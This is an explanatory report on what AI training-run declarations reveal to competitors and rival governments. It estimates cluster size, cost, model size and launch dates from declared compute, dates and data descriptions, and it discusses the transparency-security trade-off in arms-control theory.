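# Strategic and commercial information revealed by AI training-run declarations

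## What is a training-run declaration, and who could learn from it?

A training-run declaration is a report in which a developer notifies an authority of a large AI training run that is planned, under way or finished. It usually gives the amount of computing power, the dates and some account of the data. The authority may be a national regulator or an international organisation. Large training runs produce more capable AI systems, and without declarations governments may learn of a run only when the company announces the result. Developers are wary of making declarations because competitors could use these facts to work out a company's plans. Rival states could also use them to work out a country's plans.

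### Training runs, compute and thresholds

A developer trains a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, while processing an enormous amount of text and other data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages. The model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then learns through reinforcement learning to do things such as solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

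Compute means either the computing work this takes or the hardware that does it. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a training run achieves 30% of that peak, a share called utilisation. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) would keep 40,000 H100s busy for a little over three months.

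A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The threshold also exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can do frontier runs, and that each does one or two a year. Having so few declarers limits the regulatory burden, but it also makes it hard to keep a declarer's identity secret.

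The threshold is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it is getting rougher. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Yet on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A lower threshold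 would also give the receiving body records of more runs from more companies.

### The three sensitive fields

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer might have to declare about a training run, and gives the government's reason for wanting each item and the company's reason for withholding it. The most important items here are compute, timing and data.

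A government can use the compute figure to tell whether a run will cross a threshold. It can also roughly forecast the model's abilities using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training inputs and model performance. A competitor could make the same forecast and also estimate the model's cost, since compute is a large part of it.

Start and end dates let public testing institutes have staff ready when training finishes, and let cyber agencies protect the run while it is under way. Belfield also thinks early warning helps governments respond calmly, because officials who first hear of a powerful model from a corporate blog post have to react in a hurry and may overreact. A competitor could use the dates to estimate when the model will be released, and try to release its own first.

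A description of the training data helps officials judge particular dangers. For instance, a model trained on biological sequence data may have abilities with both medical and military uses. Companies guard this information partly because some have paid rights-holders for material or built datasets that their competitors don't know exist. Companies are also alleged to guard it because disclosure would reveal that they scraped copyrighted work and give evidence to plaintiffs' lawyers.

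The fields in a declaration are more informative together than separately. Scaling laws imply that compute, duration and dataset size should be in some proportion to one another, so officials can compare the three and question a declaration in which they don't fit. A competitor who knew two of them could estimate the third in the same way, so withholding a single field protects less than it seems to.

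All of this assumes the entries are true. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A rival who obtains a declaration therefore has to decide how much to trust it.

### Commercial and strategic information

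The same line of a declaration often reveals both commercial information (what a company will sell, and when) and strategic information (what a state could do, and when). For example, a developer might declare a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, lasting from March to June, that uses a good deal of biological sequence data. A competing company would infer a product launch later in the year, a training budget and perhaps a move into drug discovery. A foreign defence ministry would infer that the country hosting the run has a cluster able to do this much computation in four months, and that by the summer a developer there may have a model of some use in designing biological weapons.

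Sastry and colleagues also argue that the compute figure alone would help commercial competitors and geopolitical rivals judge how much they would need to invest to reproduce an existing model. The harms differ in how long they last. A company whose release date leaks may lose a few months of sales, but the date is worth little once the product is on the market. If a state reveals the size of its largest cluster, that information will still be accurate the next year.

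### How a declaration reaches a rival

A rival could learn what a declaration contains through lawful publication, sharing among treaty members, theft or leaking, or inference from published totals. The body that receives the declaration may also use the information itself.

Publication can be a legal duty or a choice. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage the risks of their models, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield sees public value in publishing dates and compute figures, because schools, universities and job centres could also use them to prepare, and leaves the balance between openness and secrecy to be decided separately for each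 item in a declaration.

Two companies have recently published sensitive measurements voluntarily. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, remarking that laboratories rarely share such data. So the people with the most to lose considered the harm to their competitive position real but acceptable. But both companies chose what to publish and when, which a company required to declare its training runs cannot do.

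Under a treaty, a rival may receive the information by right. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers would notify their host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. If the international body shares notifications with its members, any rival that is a member will receive them. Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger form of the problem when they discuss giving several parties a vote or veto over risky training runs, because the voters cannot decide without knowing the relevant features of the run. The Board uses the arms-control term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the general problem that information sufficient to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses to a rival. It considers the problem most acute where facts as basic as location or computing capacity could reveal other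 secrets.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues published the first clear statement of the whole problem, which focused on theft and leaking. The nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and research institutes, argued for compute as a lever of AI policy and explored mandatory reporting as one measure. They warned that a regulator collecting such reports would have great insight into the state of the frontier and the commercial and military opportunities that come with it, and that its files would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". They also thought that individual staff moving from the regulator to a competing firm, or from one country to another, could have substantial consequences for competition and security. Reporting could in this way undermine the aims it was meant to serve.

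They expected the most damage where a report gives some insight into how to advance capabilities, because a rival can often rediscover a method faster than it could have invented it. By that test, compute and dates are less sensitive, since they reveal the scale and timing of a training run but very little about its methods. A description of the data reveals more about those methods.

The number of people who see a declaration also matters. Some of these details may be known only to a select group of employees inside a laboratory, and every official copy adds readers and computer systems. Most AI development takes place on chips rented from a few large cloud companies, and in the scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the compute provider would check the developer's notification before granting access. Google is one of those providers and also trains frontier models, so a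 competitor could see a developer's notification before the run began. The 2024 warning is based on incentives. It cites no stolen reports, and hardly any reports existed at the time.

The least obvious way to learn a company's declared compute is to infer it from published totals. Suppose a regulator publishes the sum of all declared compute each year, and only two companies have declared. Each can subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. With four companies, each learns only the sum of the other three, but it can estimate one company's figure more closely if it knows that the other two did little training that year.

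Outside analysts already draw similar inferences from voluntary disclosures. OpenAI published the total power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* converts that into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Two days after Pachocki's figures came out, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, showed that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Although McCandlish's disclosure named no model, by the next day Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, was sorting Anthropic's models into those probably above 10²⁶ FLOP and those probably below, in a reply on *backslashN's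 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Rivals could still learn something from an official figure. On 30 November Sacks had associated leading frontier models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes. That may be right for the very largest models, but it would overestimate the training compute of a typical Claude model of 2026 by a factor of ten or more. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and acknowledged that correcting them put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

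The body that receives a declaration also learns from it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive policymakers might misuse the contents of a proposed registry of AI chips, and they expect powerful actors, including companies, to try to turn the state's authority to their own ends. A government is usually more than a regulator. It may also buy AI for its armed forces, subsidise one developer over another or run a national project, and officials in each of those roles would find it useful to know that a certain company's next model will be ready in June. Preventing such use requires limits on what officials may do with information they hold legitimately, since keeping outsiders away from the files doesn't restrict the officials themselves.

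The same compute figure could calm a rival government or alarm it, depending on what that government believed beforehand. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile capabilities created dangerous political pressure to strengthen the American missile programme. Accurate figures might have removed a false fear, and a declaration could do the same for a government that overestimates its rival's progress. But they also note, citing formal models of technology races, that transparency could make a race worse in some cases. A declaration might reveal a real threat to a government that believed it was well ahead, by showing that its rival was about to catch up.

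## What can a competitor work out from one declared training run?

Suppose a developer declares a training run with four entries: 5×10²⁶ FLOP of compute, a start on 1 March, an end on 29 May, and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of data. The declaration is invented, but its compute figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so some of the results can be checked against a real case. With two short formulas and some public facts about chips, a competitor could estimate the size of the developer's cluster, the cost of the run, the size of the model and the date it will go on sale, though some of these estimates are much better than others.

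### Chips and cost

The first formula relates compute to hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how it fills gaps in its database of AI models, works out the compute used to train ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that one V100 chip does in 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed the chips ran at 30% of that rate, which gives an estimate of 8.1×10²¹ operations (FLOP).

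A competitor that knows the declared compute can rearrange the formula to estimate how many chips were used. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100, performs 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 3.1×10²¹ FLOP per chip. Dividing the declared 5×10²⁶ FLOP by this gives about 161,000 chips. Running them for 90 days takes roughly 350 million chip-hours, which costs about $700 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

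A competitor can estimate the cost of a run from the compute entry alone, because cost depends on chip-hours. Estimating the size of the cluster also requires the run's dates, since 161,000 chips running for 90 days do about the same work, for about the same money, as 80,000 running for 180 days. Cluster size matters to a competitor because a company that can put 161,000 chips on one job in March can start another job of that size in June.

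The chip is the least certain input. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%, which changes the estimate only within a range of 129,000 to 214,000 chips, or about $560 million to $930 million. But if the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, an H100 works about twice as fast and 80,000 chips would be enough. Newer chips are faster still. Some developers also mix several types of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software to spread its work over Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. For a company like that, a competitor should read the result as computing power equal to 161,000 H100s, not as a count of actual chips. A declaration that named the hardware would remove most of the doubt. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register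 of frontier models that would include general information about the hardware.

Grok 4, the one known run of this size, gives a rough check on the $700 million estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million, so the estimate is about 40% too high for that run. Using an hourly price of $1.45 would remove the error.

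Either figure covers only the run itself. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and not to training runs or to serving customers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and expected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. A competitor that set aside $700 million to match the declared model would have budgeted for the successful attempt and none of the failures that led up to it. (The same distinction mattered in the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's low cost figures in January 2025.)

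### The size of the model

The second formula relates compute to the model and its data:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per active parameter per token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

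With 5×10²⁶ FLOP and 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 4.2 trillion active parameters. If the developer had declared 60 trillion tokens, it would give about 1.4 trillion. Without the declared token count, the competitor would have to guess how the developer split its compute between model size and data. A common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, would suggest 2 trillion parameters, which is about half the true size in the first case and nearly 50% above it in the second.

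The size of the model affects what the developer can charge. A finished model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so the 1.4-trillion model would take a third as much computation to run as the 4.2-trillion one. A competitor that saw 60 trillion tokens might expect a fairly cheap product for a large number of users. If it saw 20 trillion, it might expect an expensive model for difficult work, or one meant mainly for training smaller models. The competitor needs both the token count and the total computation to make these guesses about pricing, because it estimates the model's size from the two together.

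Three things can make this estimate wrong. One is that "20 trillion tokens" could mean either the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed. The formula needs the number processed, which is larger if the developer trained on the same data more than once. If the developer went through its 20 trillion tokens three times, the model has 1.4 trillion active parameters, not 4.2 trillion.

If the model uses a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, the formula gives the number of active parameters but not the total. For example, if one parameter in eight is active at a time, a model with 1.4 trillion active parameters has about 11 trillion in total. The total determines how much memory the developer needs to serve the model, so a competitor that doesn't know it could misjudge the running costs.

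The third is reinforcement learning, because the formula treats all the compute as pretraining. If half the compute went to reinforcement learning, 20 trillion pretraining tokens would imply about 2.1 trillion active parameters. The estimated number of chips would change too, because a model spends much of reinforcement learning generating attempts at tasks, and chips usually achieve lower utilisation doing this than in pretraining.

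An additional entry could resolve this for the competitor. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would record the parameter count alongside compute and the amount of data. If the developer declared 2 trillion active parameters with its 20 trillion tokens, pretraining would account for 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP, and the competitor could conclude that the remaining 2.6×10²⁶ probably went on reinforcement learning or repeated data. How a leading company divides its compute between training stages is a fact about its methods that a competitor could act on at once. The proposed register also covers compute used after pretraining, so a developer that had to enter that figure separately would reveal the division directly.

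### The launch window

A competitor would estimate when the model will go on sale by adding the developer's usual delay between training and release to the run's end date. If the developer's last four models came out two, three, three and five months after training ended, a run ending on 29 May would point to a launch between the end of July and the end of October, most likely around the end of August. That estimate would be enough for a competitor to bring its own release forward to July, or to offer customers a discount on annual contracts before the new model is available for comparison.

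Companies publish their release dates but seldom say when training ended. GPT-4 is an exception. It finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. So a competitor that saw a company's first declaration would know of few earlier gaps between the end of training and release. Each declared model that later goes on sale adds another, and by the fifth declaration the competitor could make the kind of forecast described above. End dates therefore become more sensitive as a company makes more declarations.

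The forecast also depends on what the end date refers to. If the developer gives the date pretraining ends, months of reinforcement learning may follow. If it declares the run in advance, the end date is only planned, and hardware failures or disappointing results can push it back. Safety testing might delay one release by a week and another by three months.

A three-month window may add little to what a competitor could already guess about release dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 2025 release dates of 10 June for OpenAI's o3-pro, 7 August for GPT-5 and 13 November for GPT-5.1. A competitor that expected something new from OpenAI every two or three months would have predicted these releases fairly well without seeing any declarations. But it couldn't have known in advance which release would be the important one. A declared run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would help with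 that, because a developer is unlikely to spend $700 million on a routine update.

### What the data description reveals

The declaration may describe the 20 trillion tokens as well as give their number. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data disclosures by how much they expose. At the first level, a developer documents the dataset's size and sources, how it cleaned the data, and whether the dataset includes synthetic data, meaning data that other AI models generated. This level also covers commercial details, including licences, vendors, contracts, and who labelled the data and for what pay. At the second level, the developer gives access to the data itself, for instance by answering whether it contains a particular document. A California law already requires developers to publish summaries of some first-level items, such as sources, licensing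 and the use of synthetic data.

Licences and vendors are the easiest entries for a competitor to use. If the declaration shows that the developer licensed a medical publisher's archive, the competitor can approach the same publisher, or find out that the archive is no longer available. If the declaration includes the contract, the competitor would also learn the price and could use it in its own negotiations. If it names a labelling firm, the competitor could hire the same one.

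The mix of languages in the training data may show where the developer plans to sell. A large increase in Hindi and Indonesian text, for example, might come before a launch in India and Indonesia. The evidence is weak if the text comes from the open web, because a developer running short of English text might add other languages to get more data. It is stronger if the developer paid people to write or record the material. Similarly, thousands of hours of licensed customer-service calls would suggest a product that answers phone calls, and recordings of people filling in spreadsheets one that does office work.

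If a developer declares that a quarter of its tokens were synthetic data from a model with no public name, a competitor learns that the developer has an unreleased model good enough to generate training data. A description of how the developer generated and filtered this data would reveal even more, because other companies could copy the procedure. Of everything in a data description, the procedure comes closest to the kind of leak that Sastry and colleagues thought most damaging.

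How much a competitor learns depends on how detailed the declaration is. A competitor could already guess an entry such as "web text, licensed books, code and synthetic data", which would describe any leading developer's dataset. More specific facts are hard to get any other way. Shen and colleagues find it extremely hard to check claims about training data from the finished model, because a model can learn from a document without repeating it and the same passages appear in many sources. They raise this as a problem for enforcement, but it equally hinders a competitor that buys access to the model and tries to work out what it was trained on, so the list of data vendors can stay secret for years if it isn't declared.

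### How well compute predicts the finished model

A competitor will also want to know how good the model is going to be, and could adapt a method from Epoch AI to estimate this. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. When a developer discloses nothing about a model, Epoch AI uses these curves to estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. A competitor could use the same curves to estimate the scores from the declared compute.

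The curves relating compute to scores work best within one family of models. Epoch AI warns that compute predicts scores less well when models differ in data or training methods, though the two remain correlated. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

Two models released in the summer of 2025 show how such a forecast can go wrong. Grok 4, released on 9 July, scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four weeks later, scores 150.0. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4.5, which probably took slightly less than Grok 4. A competitor that ranked the two runs by declared compute would therefore very likely have put them in the wrong order. The gap in scores is small, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for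 Grok 4 reaches 149.95, but a forecast based on compute would have put Grok 4 clearly ahead.

GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in the balance between the stages of training. Until September 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New methods for training models to reason then made the later stage far more productive, so a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training match what had taken $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold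 figure a rough estimate from limited data. If it is even roughly right, a competitor using the old curves would have mistaken a first-rate model for a mediocre one.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, causes a similar error. The small model's declared compute may be modest because the compute-intensive learning already happened when the larger model was trained. Epoch AI raises the same problem for synthetic data, asking whether a model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger model used to generate its data. If the reporting rules exclude it, a declaration of 5×10²⁵ FLOP might describe a model that got much of its ability from an earlier run ten times the size.

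General improvement in methods is another source of error. Sastry and colleagues note that reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year, while the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising. Curves fitted to last year's models will therefore tend to underestimate this year's. The bias may have grown in 2026, given the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, though larger runs could account for part of that. Better methods also make the declared cost a poor guide to what imitation will cost. If methods become twice as efficient by the time a competitor starts, it could reproduce the $700 million model for about $350 million.

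In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Small runs were still enough in 2026, at least for Anthropic. A competitor that judged by compute would think every Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP was weaker than Grok 4.

A declared compute figure is a poor forecast of a model's quality, but it may still be good evidence of the developer's strategy. Earlier generations of GPT each took about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer. If OpenAI had declared the run in advance, its competitors would have seen a much lower figure months before the launch. Some might have concluded that OpenAI was short of chips or had lost confidence in large models. Others might have recognised that it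 was relying on the later stage of training. The method would not have surprised them, because OpenAI had already shown a reasoning model in 2024, but they would have learned that the company was willing to build its main product around that method.

### What outsiders already know

A declaration harms a company only to the extent that competitors learn something new from it, and they already know a good deal. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for models on sale, with three grades of confidence. It expects 90% of true values to lie within a factor of 3 of estimates graded "confident", a factor of 10 for "likely" and a factor of 31 for "speculative". The last grade covers models such as GPT-4, for which Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a low-precision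 estimate based on benchmark scores.

If a speculative estimate puts a training run at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the actual compute could be anywhere from 1.6×10²⁵ to 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP. At the prices used above, the run could have cost anywhere from $23 million to $22 billion. A declaration would replace that range with a single figure. But if the model is already on sale, competitors can test it and see what the developer charges, so knowing the exact compute would do little to help them plan.

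Outsiders have better estimates of how much computing power each company has in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and draws on company disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts each developer's capacity into the equivalent number of H100s. The last column below compares those estimates with the 161,000 chips of the invented run.

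| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share that the invented run would occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 14% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 26% |

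Any of the five could have carried out the run, so the size of the cluster would surprise nobody. But the estimates don't show whether any of them did. The interval for OpenAI spans more than 900,000 chips, almost six times the number in the run. Only SpaceXAI's interval spans fewer chips than the run used, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* attributes to how much outsiders know about the company's Colossus data centres.

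The totals set an upper limit on the size of a single run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. A 90-day run using all of the research half at 40% utilisation would have reached about 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP. A competitor could therefore rule out a much larger run, but could not tell whether OpenAI had done one run of that size, five of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or thousands of small experiments.

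Companies' own announcements are less exact than they sound. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "well over 1 million GPUs" by the end of the year. Epoch AI thought these would probably include older chips as well as the newest, which makes the number hard to convert into computing power. Estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than OpenAI's total estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

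Securities filings give the most reliable figures, because a company that misleads investors faces legal penalties. Anthropic published a 318-page prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Forlini found in the prospectus that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. It had also committed $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. According to the prospectus, Anthropic may buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, and it has begun leasing data centres of its own under a programme called Anthropic Direct.

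Anthropic amended its filing within days, adding third-quarter results that showed revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The amendment put total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, excluding a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Even before the amendment, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that readers could work out the third-quarter results in various ways from what the company had already published.

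Competitors know years ahead what Anthropic will spend and from whom it will buy. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A training-run declaration would reveal less about the company's long-term aims.

The prospectus leaves out how Anthropic divides the money. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. The invented run lasts about three months and would take up 7% of that spending. A reader of the accounts couldn't tell whether a quarter included such a run. The commitments of $895.4 billion would pay for almost 1,300 runs of this kind, but the company could instead use all of the capacity to serve customers.

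Some competitors know more because they are also suppliers. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI too. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors these companies may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and could use this to compete with it. A supplier knows how many of its own chips a customer has rented, of what type and for how long, which are most of the inputs to the first formula. It would therefore learn less from a declaration than a competitor without that access, such as OpenAI. But Anthropic uses several suppliers, so each sees only part of its computing, and none can be sure how much goes to training.

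### Which entries add most

Once a model is on sale, a competitor can test it and see its price. While the model is in training, the competitor has only an upper limit from the capacity estimates and a total from the accounts. The competitor therefore learns most from a declaration during training, and the dates are the most useful part. If the developer declares the March run in January, a competitor can begin preparing then for a launch it would otherwise hear about in August. If the developer declares the run only when training ends, the competitor's head start shrinks from about seven months to three. After the launch, the end date only gives the competitor another interval between training and launch to use in forecasting the next release.

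From the declared compute, a competitor can estimate the cost of a run fairly well but the quality of the model only poorly. Although most reporting schemes centre on compute, it is useful mainly in combination with other information. It helps a competitor identify which of a company's many releases deserves attention, and work out a model's size from a token count. The data description is valuable to a competitor only if it is detailed, and unlike the dates, it stays valuable after the launch.

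Declarations of models that never go on sale may be the most revealing. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that fell short. OpenAI released it anyway, under a lower number, so outsiders could judge it. If the company had shelved it, outsiders might never have known that a run of that size had disappointed. A declaration would have left a record of a very large run with no product after it. A competitor planning a similar run might then have changed its plans and saved several hundred million dollars. But it could also have misread the declaration, because developers may keep a successful model for their own research or use it to train smaller ones, and outsiders couldn't tell these cases from a failure.

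## What do declarations reveal about a country's plans?

A foreign government can add up the training compute declared by every developer in a country, compare the total with what the country's chips could supply, and track how both change. Suppose a country declares AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed for the invented run, these chips can supply about 6.2×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If the country's developers declare training runs totalling 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP over the same period, the foreign government learns that about 60% of the capacity goes to inference (running finished models for users), experiments too small to declare, or undisclosed work.

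The 60% is approximate because it depends on utilisation. The undeclared share would be 46% if the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed, and 68% if they achieved 50%. A worried defence ministry would still notice that the missing 3.7×10²⁷ FLOP is enough for seven secret runs the size of Grok 4's. But it is at least as likely that the compute went to inference and experiments. OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving customers would leave at least half of its compute outside declared runs, so an honest country could easily show a gap of this size. To prove its honesty, it would also have to let the rival examine its inference and experiments.

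### What a series of declarations adds

Suppose that in the next quarter the same country declares 2.3 million chips and runs totalling 5×10²⁷ FLOP. Declared training now occupies about 1.6 million chips, up from 0.8 million. Only 300,000 chips are new, so the country must have taken at least 500,000 off other work within three months. A rival can therefore see how fast the country can mobilise compute, which it couldn't learn from either quarter's figures alone.

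The declarations may also reveal bottlenecks. If the number of chips rises by 300,000 but the amount of training stays flat, the new chips may still lack electricity or networking equipment. If runs at one site keep finishing weeks late, the site is probably unreliable. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that records of chip availability and outages could show how dependable a country's whole computing base is.

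Entries for hardware and location show how much the country depends on other countries. If a rival learned that nine-tenths of the declared chips were American and a third of the runs took place in Malaysia, it would know which export ban would do the most damage and which government to pressure.

Over several years, the dates would show when each laboratory usually starts its large runs. If the country's leading developer has started one every March and September, a September without one might mean that the developer is having problems or has moved the work somewhere undeclared. Daley thinks that even a series of aggregate reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine the reports with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring and publications.

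Military sites may stand out because they don't appear in run declarations. Suppose a country declares twelve large clusters, and eleven of them host declared runs at some point. The twelfth has 150,000 chips and never hosts one. It may just serve customers, but a foreign intelligence agency would look at it first.

### Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control

A country could have good reason to refuse these declarations even if it were keeping all its promises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory around this reason, the transparency-security trade-off.

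Governments spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. Two rivals could avoid the waste of an arms race by negotiating the outcome it would produce. Both would be better off, so it is puzzling that rivals hardly ever do this.

The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this cannot be the whole answer, because a state can always give the other side's inspectors more access. With enough access, the other side would detect cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other.

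Coe and Vaynman also assume that giving inspectors access reveals more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as monitoring too, and note that these may allow unintended inferences about what a state has not disclosed. Monitoring under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement (the security requirement).

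They express this in a model of two states. One may secretly try to arm. The other watches, and can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Leaving out a small discount on future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the total value that the agreement saves the two states, G is what the first state gains by succeeding, and k is what the attempt costs. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating, and the left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, which arises because the other state withdraws the rewards of the agreement if it detects the attempt or sees the finished weapon.

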